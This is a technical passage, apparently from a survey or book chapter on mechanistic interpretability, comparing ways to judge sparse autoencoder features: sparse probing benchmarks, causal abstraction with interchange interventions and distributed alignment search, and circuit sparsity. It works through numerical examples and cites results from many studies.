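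$$\left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{x \in T_1} z_i(x) - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{x \in T_0} z_i(x)\right|$$

The researcher can then measure how well the node with the largest gap separates new texts by itself, or train a probe on the $k$ nodes with the largest gaps, which is called $k$-sparse probing. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for example, uses the activation of the best node directly as the score and combines the best five nodes by logistic regression. Results are often given as an AUC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it.

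A circuit that depends on a concept should need only one edge to read it if one node is enough to capture the concept, but may need 16 edges if the concept is spread over 16 nodes. Agreement with probes therefore indirectly estimates circuit sparsity for the chosen concepts, provided that the model's circuits read those concepts.

### Sparse probing results

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of SAE nodes with ordinary probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and trained probes on the last token's activations in Gemma 2 9B. Some probes used the full activation vector, and others used the best 16 or 128 SAE nodes.

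For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average score, although they were chosen on 14 tasks. They also didn't help when training examples were scarce or when one class was rare. In direct comparisons, logistic regression on the full vector did better than SAE probes when some labels were wrong and when the test texts differed from the training texts.

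SAE probes beat the alternatives on 2.2 percent of the tasks. This share rose to 19.6 percent when the SAE probes could use each node's highest activation anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens. Other studies have reported better results for SAE probes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, argues that these findings need not conflict, because the studies differ in their classifiers, their baselines and how they combine tokens.

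Losing to an ordinary probe doesn't show that an SAE has the wrong nodes, because the probe can use every dimension of the activation vector. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage. But SAEs also do worse than ordinary probes on the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), where the true features are known. The probes detected these features with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88.

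The scores of single nodes are more informative for choosing nodes, but a high score can mislead. One node in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the same texts, because the node isn't active on the French phrase. Another node identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78, but it responds to strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation.

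The study also found that SAEs with more active entries made better probes. Choosing dictionaries by this score would therefore tend to produce larger per-input graphs.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made sparse probing one of eight standard tests for SAEs, using 35 tasks from five datasets. All the SAEs tested clearly beat the 0.65 scored by a baseline that used individual coordinates of the residual stream. However, their scores fell within a narrow range, so the test did little to separate them.

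SAEs with randomly fixed parts do almost as well on this criterion as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues fixed an SAE's dictionary directions at random values and trained only the rest. In one comparison on Gemma 2 2B, the best single nodes had an average accuracy of 0.70, the same as in a fully trained SAE. When they fixed the encoder at random instead, the accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With 73,728 nodes in each dictionary, some will match a concept by chance.

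Chanin (2026) tested the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that a version with the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues was the most reliable of the measures examined. When Chanin repeated the test on the same SAE with different random seeds, this version's single-node accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.001, compared with 0.009 for the original version.

Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with known features. SAEs whose best single nodes scored higher in probing tended to have directions closer to the true features, with a rank correlation of 0.70. As a control, Chanin probed for features the SAEs had no room to learn, and the correlation was 0.01. With 16 nodes, though, almost every SAE detected the features it had room for with over 99 percent accuracy, even though the average cosine similarity between learned directions and true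 features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across SAEs. Sparse probing can therefore identify poor dictionaries but hardly distinguishes among good ones.

Two other SAEBench measures record how ablating nodes changes a probe's accuracy. Chanin advises against using either. Scores on both can get worse as an SAE trains, and one measure ranked a dictionary made of the true features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

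### Dictionaries built from labels

Researchers can also use labels to build a whole dictionary, rather than training a probe for each concept, and measure SAEs against it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* for a task where GPT-2 must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object.

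An earlier study had traced the circuit for this task, and Makelov and colleagues took three attributes from it: the name of the indirect object (IO), the repeated name (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos). The vector for each value of an attribute is a difference in means. For example,

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a],$$

where $a$ is the activation of one component, such as the output of an attention head. The dictionary then approximates each activation as

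$$a \approx \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}},$$

so three entries are active on every prompt.

To test the labeled dictionary, the researchers edited activations, for instance by subtracting the vector for IO = Mary and adding the one for another name. They then checked whether the model predicted the same next token as when they inserted the activation from a prompt that contained the new name. Inserting an activation from another prompt is called an interchange intervention, and it is central to causal abstraction. The dictionary did well on this test. It also split the attention scores into interactions between pairs of entries. Most of these were near zero, and the few large ones matched the known circuit. In this case, nodes that agreed with well-chosen labels also gave a sparse graph.

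When the researchers replaced activations with SAE reconstructions, the model could still do the task if the SAE had been trained on task prompts, but not if it had been trained on general web text. In the editing test, they could remove one SAE entry and add another. TopK SAEs trained on the task came close to the labeled dictionary, especially when the researchers chose the entries that worked best for each edit, but did less well when they chose the entries that best matched the label. So the entries that agree most with a concept are not always the best ones for changing it.

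A dictionary with a separate entry for every combination of two names and their order, about 100,000 in all, could make any edit by swapping one entry, but the swap would replace all three attributes at once. To guard against such composed features, Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

The main limitation is that someone has to choose the attributes. Makelov and colleagues call this choice crucial, and they could base theirs on a circuit that other researchers had already found. Most behaviors have no known circuit, and finding one is the reason for choosing nodes.

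### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe is trained only to predict labels, so its training does not depend on what later layers do with the activations. Researchers had shown by 2021 that a probe can accurately read a property that matters little to the model's behavior, as Shafran and Geva (2026) recount in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a related case in which models were asked whether one thing causes another. A probe could recover the direction of cause from the models' activations even though their yes-or-no answers failed to express it.

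Shafran and Geva measured how common this is across 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first worked out which small changes to an activation affect the model's output. In a typical context, the output was sensitive to only about 23 to 47 directions, or roughly 1 percent of the residual stream's dimensions.

They then trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the largest average effect on the output. Median accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. But adding the new probes' directions to the activations was 17 to 118 percent more effective, depending on the model, than adding the ordinary probes' directions at making the model express the concept. Ordinary probes had evidently relied in part on directions that predict the label but barely influence the output. The experiment measured only effects on the next few tokens, so some of those directions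 might still matter later in the text.

### Reading directions and writing directions

Even when the model uses a feature, the best direction for reading it may differ from the best direction for changing it. Two features in a plane are enough to show this. Let

$$x = a f_1 + b f_2, \qquad f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = (0.6, 0.8).$$

Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. To raise $a$ by 1 without changing $b$, we add $f_1$. But reading along $f_1$ gives $f_1 \cdot x = a + 0.6b$, which includes interference from the other feature. To read $a$ alone, we need a vector $r$ with $r \cdot f_1 = 1$ and $r \cdot f_2 = 0$. The only solution is

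$$r = (1, -0.75).$$

A probe with enough data will learn this direction, since it removes the interference. It is a bad direction for changing the feature, however, because

$$r = 1.56 f_1 - 0.94 f_2.$$

Adding $r$ to the activation raises $a$ by 1.56 and also lowers $b$ by 0.94.

The two directions also differ when we try to delete the feature. If we remove the component of $x$ along $r$, what remains is proportional to $0.6a + b$, so another probe could still recover some information about $a$. If we remove the component along $f_1$, only $0.8b$ remains.

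*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the writing direction the pattern and the reading direction the filter. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the filter is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the pattern. The pattern and filter have the same direction for every concept only if the activations vary equally in all directions. The difference in means gives the pattern only if the features vary independently. If $f_2$ is present in 80 percent of the texts with $f_1$ and 20 percent of those without it, the difference in means is $f_1 + 0.6f_2$, and adding it to the activations would change both features.

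This affects the cosine score. A dictionary whose directions are exactly $f_1$ and $f_2$ is correct, but the cosine similarity between $f_1$ and the probe $r$ is only 0.8. A dictionary that contained $r$ would score 1, although $r$ is the wrong direction to add. An SAE has separate vectors for the two roles, so it is fairer to compare a probe with the encoder and a difference in means with the decoder.

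*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found in a similar two-dimensional simulation that a classifier's weights turned away from the true concept direction to avoid unrelated variation, while the pattern recovered that direction. In Shafran and Geva's experiments, the difference in means also had more influence on the output than an ordinary probe's direction. But *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that adding the difference in means fails when a concept is present in a layer but its direction doesn't line up with the model's output weights.

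### Probes for animals and attributes

In the example of 1,000 animals and 50 attributes, probes for "elephant" and "size" both succeed because both features are linearly readable. If the animals' directions are random, the activations vary about equally in all directions, so each probe also points in the direction of its feature.

The table compares the three dictionaries, assuming that all the animals are equally common and that the biggest 500 count as "large". The approximate figures are typical values for random directions.

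| Dictionary | Best cosine with "elephant" | Best cosine with "size" | Best node's AUC for "elephant" | Best node's AUC for "large" | Global edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1 | about 0.46 | 1 | 0.501 | 10,100 |
| Attributes | about 0.34 | 1 | about 0.99 | 1 | 5,010 |
| Both, at half strength | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15,110 |

The half-strength dictionary has the best result on every probe score, but its graph has the most edges. The dictionary scores well because it contains every direction that the circuits read, and halving a node's values changes neither its direction nor how well it separates texts. But the nodes' values are only half as large as those the circuits use, so every circuit needs extra edges. None of the scores reflects this problem, which Bushnaq describes in *The features a model thinks in*.

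The attribute dictionary's score of 0.99 for "elephant" is misleading too, because the dictionary has no elephant node. Elephants are usually so extreme on one of the 50 attributes that fewer than 1 percent of other animals match them. A single node can therefore detect a concept almost perfectly even when a circuit for that concept needs 50 edges.

### Checking concepts chosen in advance

Probes are still useful for testing a specific claim about a concept. If an ordinary probe can't find a concept in a layer, a researcher has little reason to look for a node that represents it there. If a probe finds the concept but no single node matches it, the dictionary has probably split the concept or missed it. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no individual SAE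 node passed the researchers' tests for the same quantity. Probes can also show where a node fails, as in the example of the French living rooms, and SAEBench uses them to find words on which absorption keeps a node from activating.

These checks cover only concepts that someone has thought to label, and Karvonen and colleagues note that such concepts are a small fraction of what a dictionary contains. They also don't help much when the researcher has the wrong concept in mind, as the team that studied line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku did at first.

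## Causal abstraction as a criterion

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so causal abstraction tests nodes by changing them. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm for how the network solves a task, then matches each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network. If the match is right, changing a part of the network should affect the network's output in the same way that changing the matching variable affects the algorithm's output.

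### Matching a network to an algorithm

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it computes $(a + b) + c$. This algorithm has one intermediate variable, $S = a + b$, and its output is $S + c$. Correct outputs can't confirm that the network uses this algorithm, because a network that computes $a + (b + c)$ gives the same outputs.

The researcher thinks a certain group of neurons holds $S$ and tests this with two inputs, a base $(1, 2, 3)$ and a source $(5, 4, 8)$. On the source, $S$ is 9. Running the algorithm on the base with $S$ set to 9 gives $9 + 3 = 12$ instead of 6. To make the same change in the network, the researcher runs it on the source, records the activations of the chosen neurons, and inserts them while running the network on the base. This procedure is called an interchange intervention. An output of 12 supports the match. If the neurons actually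 held $b + c$, the output would be $1 + 12 = 13$, and if they held only $a$, it would be $5 + 2 + 3 = 10$.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the general condition. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm, and $\tau$ a map that translates the network's states and interventions into the algorithm's. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $I \leftarrow i$,

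$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Under causal abstraction, intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's variables must give the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

"Constructive" means that each variable has its own part of the network, with no overlap between parts. This matters because someone choosing nodes needs to know where in the network each variable is, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that two models can agree under all corresponding interventions without their agreement showing this.

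Large networks rarely meet the condition exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The score depends on which inputs are tested. If $b$ were 0 in every test, neurons that hold $a$ would score as well as neurons that hold $a + b$.

### Learning the subspace

Swapping neurons works only if each variable has its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues show how swapping can fail in a network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1. The network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get the values of two neurons, and outputs "true" if those values sum to more than 1.8.

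With $(0, 1)$ as the base and $(1, 1)$ as the source, the neurons hold $(-0.34, 0.94)$ and $(0.60, 1.28)$ respectively. If the first neuron holds the first input, copying its value from the source should change the output to "true". But the copy gives $(0.60, 0.94)$, which sums to 1.54, so the output stays "false". If we undo the rotation before swapping, the coordinates are the inputs themselves. Copying the first coordinate then gives $(1, 1)$, the neurons sum to 1.88, and the output is "true". In these coordinates, the network passes every such test.

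In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it by gradient descent. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions $k$ for the variable. For each pair of inputs, DAS rotates both activation vectors, copies $k$ coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back, and runs the remaining layers. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the output closer to the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed. If the columns of $V$ are the $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that DAS has learned, the swap is

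$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + VV^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes this as a replacement for searching by hand.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on small networks that compute whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, that is, whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$. One algorithm for this task first computes the two equalities separately. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found subspaces for the two equalities with an IIA of 100 percent, while the best match to groups of neurons scored 73 percent. Another algorithm stores $w$ until the final step, and for it DAS scored about 50 percent, which is chance. Both algorithms solve the task perfectly, so an algorithm can give all the right answers and still fail the test.

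### SAE features in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of test to compare different kinds of nodes. In one track of this Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, each task comes with an algorithm, and the goal is to find where a language model stores one of the algorithm's variables. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though not every task uses all four.

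Two of the tasks are multiple-choice questions, one about the colors of objects and one about grade-school science. For both, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then retrieves the answer at that position. In two-digit addition, the variable is the carry. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the carry changes from 1 to 0, and the answer should change from 42 to 32. A fourth task concerns the country, continent and language of a city. The last is the indirect-object task with Mary and John, which uses a different score based on logits.

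DAS learns a subspace for each variable. For neurons and SAE features, the researchers trained a mask that selects which ones to swap. "Neurons" here means the individual coordinates of any hidden vector, including those in the residual stream. The simplest baseline swaps the whole hidden vector. The table gives the IIA for Llama 3.1 8B in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

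| Variable | DAS subspace | Selected neurons | Selected SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer (colors) | 78 (93) | 57 (66) | 56 (66) | 49 (69) |
| Position of the answer (science) | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| The answer itself (colors) | 90 (99) | 85 (98) | 74 (99) | 74 (100) |
| The carried one | 52 (66) | 52 (64) | 41 (60) | 35 (46) |
| A city's continent | 69 (77) | 64 (69) | 64 (73) | 52 (61) |

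Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for locating these variables. That is a poor result for SAEs, since the coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. It also differs from SAEBench, where SAE nodes clearly beat single coordinates at detecting concepts. But SAEBench's sparse probing test allows only a few nodes, whereas IIA doesn't depend on how many nodes the mask selects, so coordinates can score well on IIA even when a variable is spread over hundreds of them.

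DAS has the best averages overall, which is unsurprising because it is the only one of these methods that learns its directions from the algorithm.

Some tests are easy to pass by replacing the whole vector. This scores perfectly for the answer itself because, once the model has computed an answer, replacing the vector replaces the answer too. The city task is harder to pass this way because half of its base prompts ask about an attribute that the swap should leave unchanged. For example, inserting a city's continent must not also change its language.

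Low IIA scores are harder to interpret. For the variable representing the carried 1, Gemma's results were at chance and Llama's were only slightly better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate. The first explanation fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama adds with circles of several periods. A low IIA can therefore mean that the researcher chose either the wrong nodes or the wrong algorithm.

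### When SAE features can replace a learned subspace

SAE features might do better in some layers and models than in others. *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examines when a few features from an existing SAE can reproduce the effect of a DAS subspace. Its method, causal sparse distillation, trains a second intervention to match the DAS intervention using only a small set of SAE features.

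Two measurements made beforehand predicted how much of the effect survived. One is the cosine similarity between the subspace and the closest SAE decoder directions. The other is the decoder's stable rank, which measures how evenly its directions spread over the available dimensions. Across Gemma and Qwen models, the two together had an $R^2$ of 0.89 on held-out cases, while model size alone had −2.00, which is worse than always guessing the average.

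The paper also compared the chosen features with random sets of the same size. On the multiple-choice task, the chosen features did better in layers where DAS worked. On the city task, random sets could recover the effect about as well. High recovery is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the right nodes. Sparse probing had a similar problem, since random dictionaries could match trained ones.

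The method of selecting features also matters. A companion paper, *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces*, uses synthetic data in which the right features are known. When other features were correlated with the right ones, causal sparse distillation still identified the right set exactly, while a learned mask of the kind used in MIB failed. The mask may therefore explain some of the weakness of SAE features in MIB.

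### Patching a direction that the network doesn't use

Even a perfect IIA can come from a direction that plays no part in the network's normal computation. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ through three hidden units:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

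The first unit changes with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0. Only the third carries the number to the output.

With base $x = 1$ and source $x = 5$, patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden units from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, which matches the source's output. The same happens for any other pair, so this direction scores 100 percent. But swapping either of the first two units alone does not change the output. The patch uses the variation in the first unit to activate the second, which is otherwise dormant.

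Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to find a direction in an MLP's hidden activations that seemed to encode which of the two names came first. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47 percent, although patching the MLP's entire activation slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent. The same kind of removal had much less effect on a direction in the residual stream, which flipped 75 percent of the model's predictions before the removal and 63 percent after.

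Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the third hidden unit, which everyone agrees is the right one, fails the same removal test. Part of its direction also lies among the combinations that the output weights ignore, and without that part, patching from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8. Wu and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, since a network's activations generally vary in directions that later weights ignore.

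They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. By contrast, they got scores of around 85 percent in their own study of another language model, Alpaca.

The reply shows that the removal test alone can't identify an illusion, and that a low IIA should have been a warning. But it doesn't account for the three-unit network, where the misleading direction scores 100 percent. Wu and colleagues would describe that direction as a real fact about how the network responds to interventions. That is true, and it may be enough for someone who wants to control the network. But a causal graph should show the path the computation takes on ordinary inputs, and here that path runs only through the third unit, which is obvious from the weights but can't be inferred from the interchange score.

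### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS restricts the map between network and algorithm to a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let the map be any reversible function. They proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, as long as interventions use only values that real inputs can produce.

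The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any output. These are enough, roughly, because a sufficiently flexible map can recover each input from its activation vector. It can then arrange the vectors so that each swap gives one that produces the output the algorithm requires. The network needs to supply little more than a unique label for each input, because the map supplies the rest.

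The proof only shows that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They used the indirect-object task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had a single variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, IIA reached 100 percent even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Rotations gave more sensible results. In the largest model, their IIA rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end.

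The flexible map scored low on test sentences containing names absent from its training data. Testing with new names is therefore a useful check, although the theorem doesn't depend on whether a map generalizes.

Any restriction on the map is an assumption about how the network stores its variables. If we only allow swaps of whole neurons, we assume that each variable has its own neurons, whereas allowing rotations assumes that each has its own linear subspace, perpendicular to the others. A rotation can isolate the weekday plane or the six dimensions of the character-counting curve, but it can't give separate coordinates to more variables than there are dimensions. An algorithm with one variable for each feature in superposition would therefore fail the test, even if the network used all of them.

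Rotations can also find structure where there is none if the network is large enough. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks for the equality task. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but the IIA increased when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. An IIA score is therefore more informative when compared with the score on a random network of the same size.

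Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity. They advise restricting the map to linear functions when there is independent reason to think the features are linear.

### The analyst's choice of variables

Some algorithms pass the test even when the map has no flexibility. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that any network $h$ has a trivial causal model whose only hidden variable, $v_1 = h(U)$, holds the network's output for the input $U$. At the other extreme, a network is a perfect abstraction of itself, with every neuron as a variable. Both models pass, but neither explains anything. The algorithms between these extremes differ in their level of detail, and the researcher has to choose that level. Sutter and colleagues also cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at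 Once* (2025) for the result that many different algorithms can align with the same network.

Critics argued in 2026 that this problem can't be solved within causal inference, because its methods require variables that are already well defined. They compare it to epidemiology, where nobody can answer "does obesity cause death?" without first specifying how a person's weight would change and over what period, and each version is a different causal question. Similarly, a researcher has to decide what counts as truthful before claiming that an attention head makes a model truthful. A rule such as "use only linear maps" is another such choice. The critics recommend that researchers describe each variable in plain language, check by hand that examples match the description, and publish the procedure.

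The problem is less severe for neural networks than for obesity in one respect, since a researcher can specify and repeat a change to an activation vector exactly. But the researcher may still not know what the changed variable represents. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* reports that DAS found a subspace in three language models that seemed to encode whether a piece of arithmetic was true, and that changing it could correct the models' mistakes. On new examples, however, a probe of the subspace predicted the models' own verdicts perfectly and the actual truth only at chance, so the subspace encoded those verdicts, not whether the arithmetic was true.

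Joshi and colleagues make the related point that evidence can only narrow the explanations down to those that the available tests can't distinguish. They compare this with two iron filings, one of which is magnetized. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. For a network, a new pair of inputs or a rival algorithm can reveal a difference that earlier tests missed, but only if someone thinks of it.

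### Two abstractions at one site

Geiger and colleagues found two algorithms that fit the same subspace of a trained model. They studied a version of the language model BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs that differ in a single word, such as "taxi" in the first sentence and "car" in the second. DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that matched a yes-or-no variable for whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 100 percent.

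They then learned a second rotation inside this subspace, which split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with an IIA of up to 98 percent. A graph with one node for "entails" and a graph with two nodes for "taxi" and "car" therefore both pass at the same site, but only the second shows that later layers still have to compare the words. When the researchers tried to split the equality subspace in the same way, IIA was only about 50 percent, so this network had stored the result of the comparison itself.

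Bushnaq's example of animals and attributes has the same ambiguity, even though all its features are linear. In the version with four animals, the bear is at $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the pig at $(0.6, -0.8)$, where the coordinates are size and furriness. One possible algorithm has a single variable, the animal's identity, which takes four values, and looks up everything else from it. Another has two variables, size and furriness, and recognizes a bear by computing $0.8 \times \text{size} + 0.6 \times \text{furriness}$ and applying a threshold. The table shows what happens when the base text is about a pig and the source text is about a bear.

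| Variable changed | Activation after the swap | Input to the bear circuit | Input to the size circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the animal | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Size only | (0.8, −0.8) | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Furriness only | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.84 | 0.6 |

Each row matches the corresponding algorithm's prediction, as do the results for every other pair of animals. Both algorithms therefore have an IIA of 100 percent, although one graph has a node for the animal and the other has nodes for its attributes.

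The attribute algorithm passes more kinds of test because it also covers swaps that produce no real animal, such as $(0.8, -0.8)$. But counting the interventions a model covers is a poor way to choose between models, because it always favors the more detailed one, and the most detailed model is the network itself.

The two algorithms can't share one alignment either. A constructive abstraction assigns each variable its own part of the network, but the animal's identity takes up the whole plane, including the size axis, so a researcher who wants both "bear" and "size" as nodes has to run two analyses.

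Separate analyses have an advantage over a dictionary because each one can use a direction suited to a single circuit. If a researcher tests only the bear circuit's output, swapping the single direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ gives a perfect score, and swapping $(1, 0)$ does the same for the size circuit. These directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so no rotation could make them separate coordinates, but two runs of DAS can find them one at a time. Repeating this for every circuit in the full example would give each circuit its own variable and reduce the total to 110 edges. But the researcher would first have to know that all 110 circuits exist and have an algorithm ready for each.

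## Circuit sparsity as a criterion

To measure circuit sparsity, a researcher finds circuits for the same behaviors using each candidate set of nodes, then compares the circuits' sizes at equal faithfulness. Unlike causal abstraction, this doesn't require a hypothesized algorithm to compare with the network.

### Sparse activations, sparse circuits and sparse weights

"Sparsity" can refer to three different properties. Activations are sparse if each node is active on only a few inputs. Circuits are sparse if most nodes have no connection to most other nodes. The network's own weights are sparse if most of them are zero.

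Ordinary SAE training rewards sparse activations, but these don't guarantee sparse circuits, as the 1,000 edges into Bushnaq's size circuit showed. Circuits can also be sparse when activations aren't. For example, a node for the current position in a line of text would be active on every token but might feed only two later nodes.

Sparse weights guarantee sparse circuits if the nodes are the network's own neurons and residual stream coordinates, because a zero weight is a missing edge. But this requires training the network with sparse weights from the start, which takes a lot of compute. For an existing network, one can instead look for nodes with few connections, as Jacobian SAEs do.

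### What to count

A circuit's size depends on its units. Circuits in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, or the edges between them. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) extends the benchmark to single neurons and SAE features at single tokens. Fifty MLP blocks contain far more computation than fifty neurons, so node counts are comparable only between graphs with similar units.

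The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the components, and takes the area under the curve. Half of this score comes from circuits that contain 50 to 100 percent of the components. Even a random ordering of the components gains about 0.25 over that range, because the circuit eventually includes every component. Arora and colleagues therefore propose a second score that puts circuit size on a logarithmic scale. With the same ten sizes, the range from 50 to 100 percent would make up a tenth of the score, and the range from 0.1 to 10 percent would make up two thirds. The second score could therefore favor a set of nodes with highly faithful small circuits even if another set scored higher on the first.

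Connections are rarely exactly zero, so researchers usually count only the edges above some threshold, and the threshold can change the result. Suppose four later nodes read from a two-dimensional space. The matrices below describe the same connections with two choices of source nodes, whose axes differ by a 10-degree rotation. Rows are later nodes and columns are source nodes.

$$W_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & 0.17 \\ 0.17 & 0.98 \\ -0.17 & 0.98 \\ 0.98 & -0.17 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.34 & 0.94 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0.94 & -0.34 \end{pmatrix}$$

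| Edges counted | Choice A | Choice B |
|---|---|---|
| All that aren't zero | 8 | 6 |
| Larger than 0.2 | 4 | 6 |
| Larger than 0.5 | 4 | 4 |

Choice B is sparser without a threshold, choice A is sparser with a threshold of 0.2, and the two are equally sparse at 0.5. Deleting A's weak edges also makes its first and fourth rows identical, so the graph no longer distinguishes those two nodes. The researcher can find out whether this matters only by deleting the same edges from the running model and measuring faithfulness again.

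The size of a weight also depends on the node's units. If we double a node's activation and halve its outgoing weights, the computation stays the same, but some edges may fall below the threshold. Multiplying each weight by the source's activation avoids this. The researcher still has to choose between per-input and global graphs, and that choice reversed the ranking for the animals and attributes.

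### Why prefer fewer edges?

A graph with few edges has a shorter description than one with many. Two layers with 1,000 nodes each have a million possible edges between them. At 8 bits per weight, listing the weights of all the edges takes 8 million bits. If only 3,000 of the edges exist, each takes about 20 bits to identify and 8 bits for its weight, or about 84,000 bits in total.

*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies this reasoning to SAEs. It treats an SAE as a code for transmitting activations and argues that sparsity is a special case of minimizing description length. A sparser code can have a longer description. Naming one entry takes about 10 bits in a dictionary of 1,000 and about 20 in a dictionary of a million. An activation vector with three active entries in the small dictionary therefore takes about 30 bits, while one with two active entries in the large dictionary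 takes about 40, not counting the entries' values. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* applies the same principle to a network's mechanisms instead of its activations, and calls the quantity to minimize "mechanistic description length".

Fewer edges also make it easier to study the parts of a network separately. If a node depends on three others that are each either on or off, a researcher can check all eight combinations. With 50 such inputs, there are about $10^{15}$ combinations, which is too many to check.

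Besides being convenient, sparse graphs have another advantage: there is reason to think they are more likely to contain the right nodes. If we take a sparse matrix of connections and rotate its nodes at random, nearly every entry becomes nonzero. A very sparse graph is therefore unlikely to arise by chance, so finding one suggests that the nodes follow the structure of the computation.

### When sparsity identifies the variables

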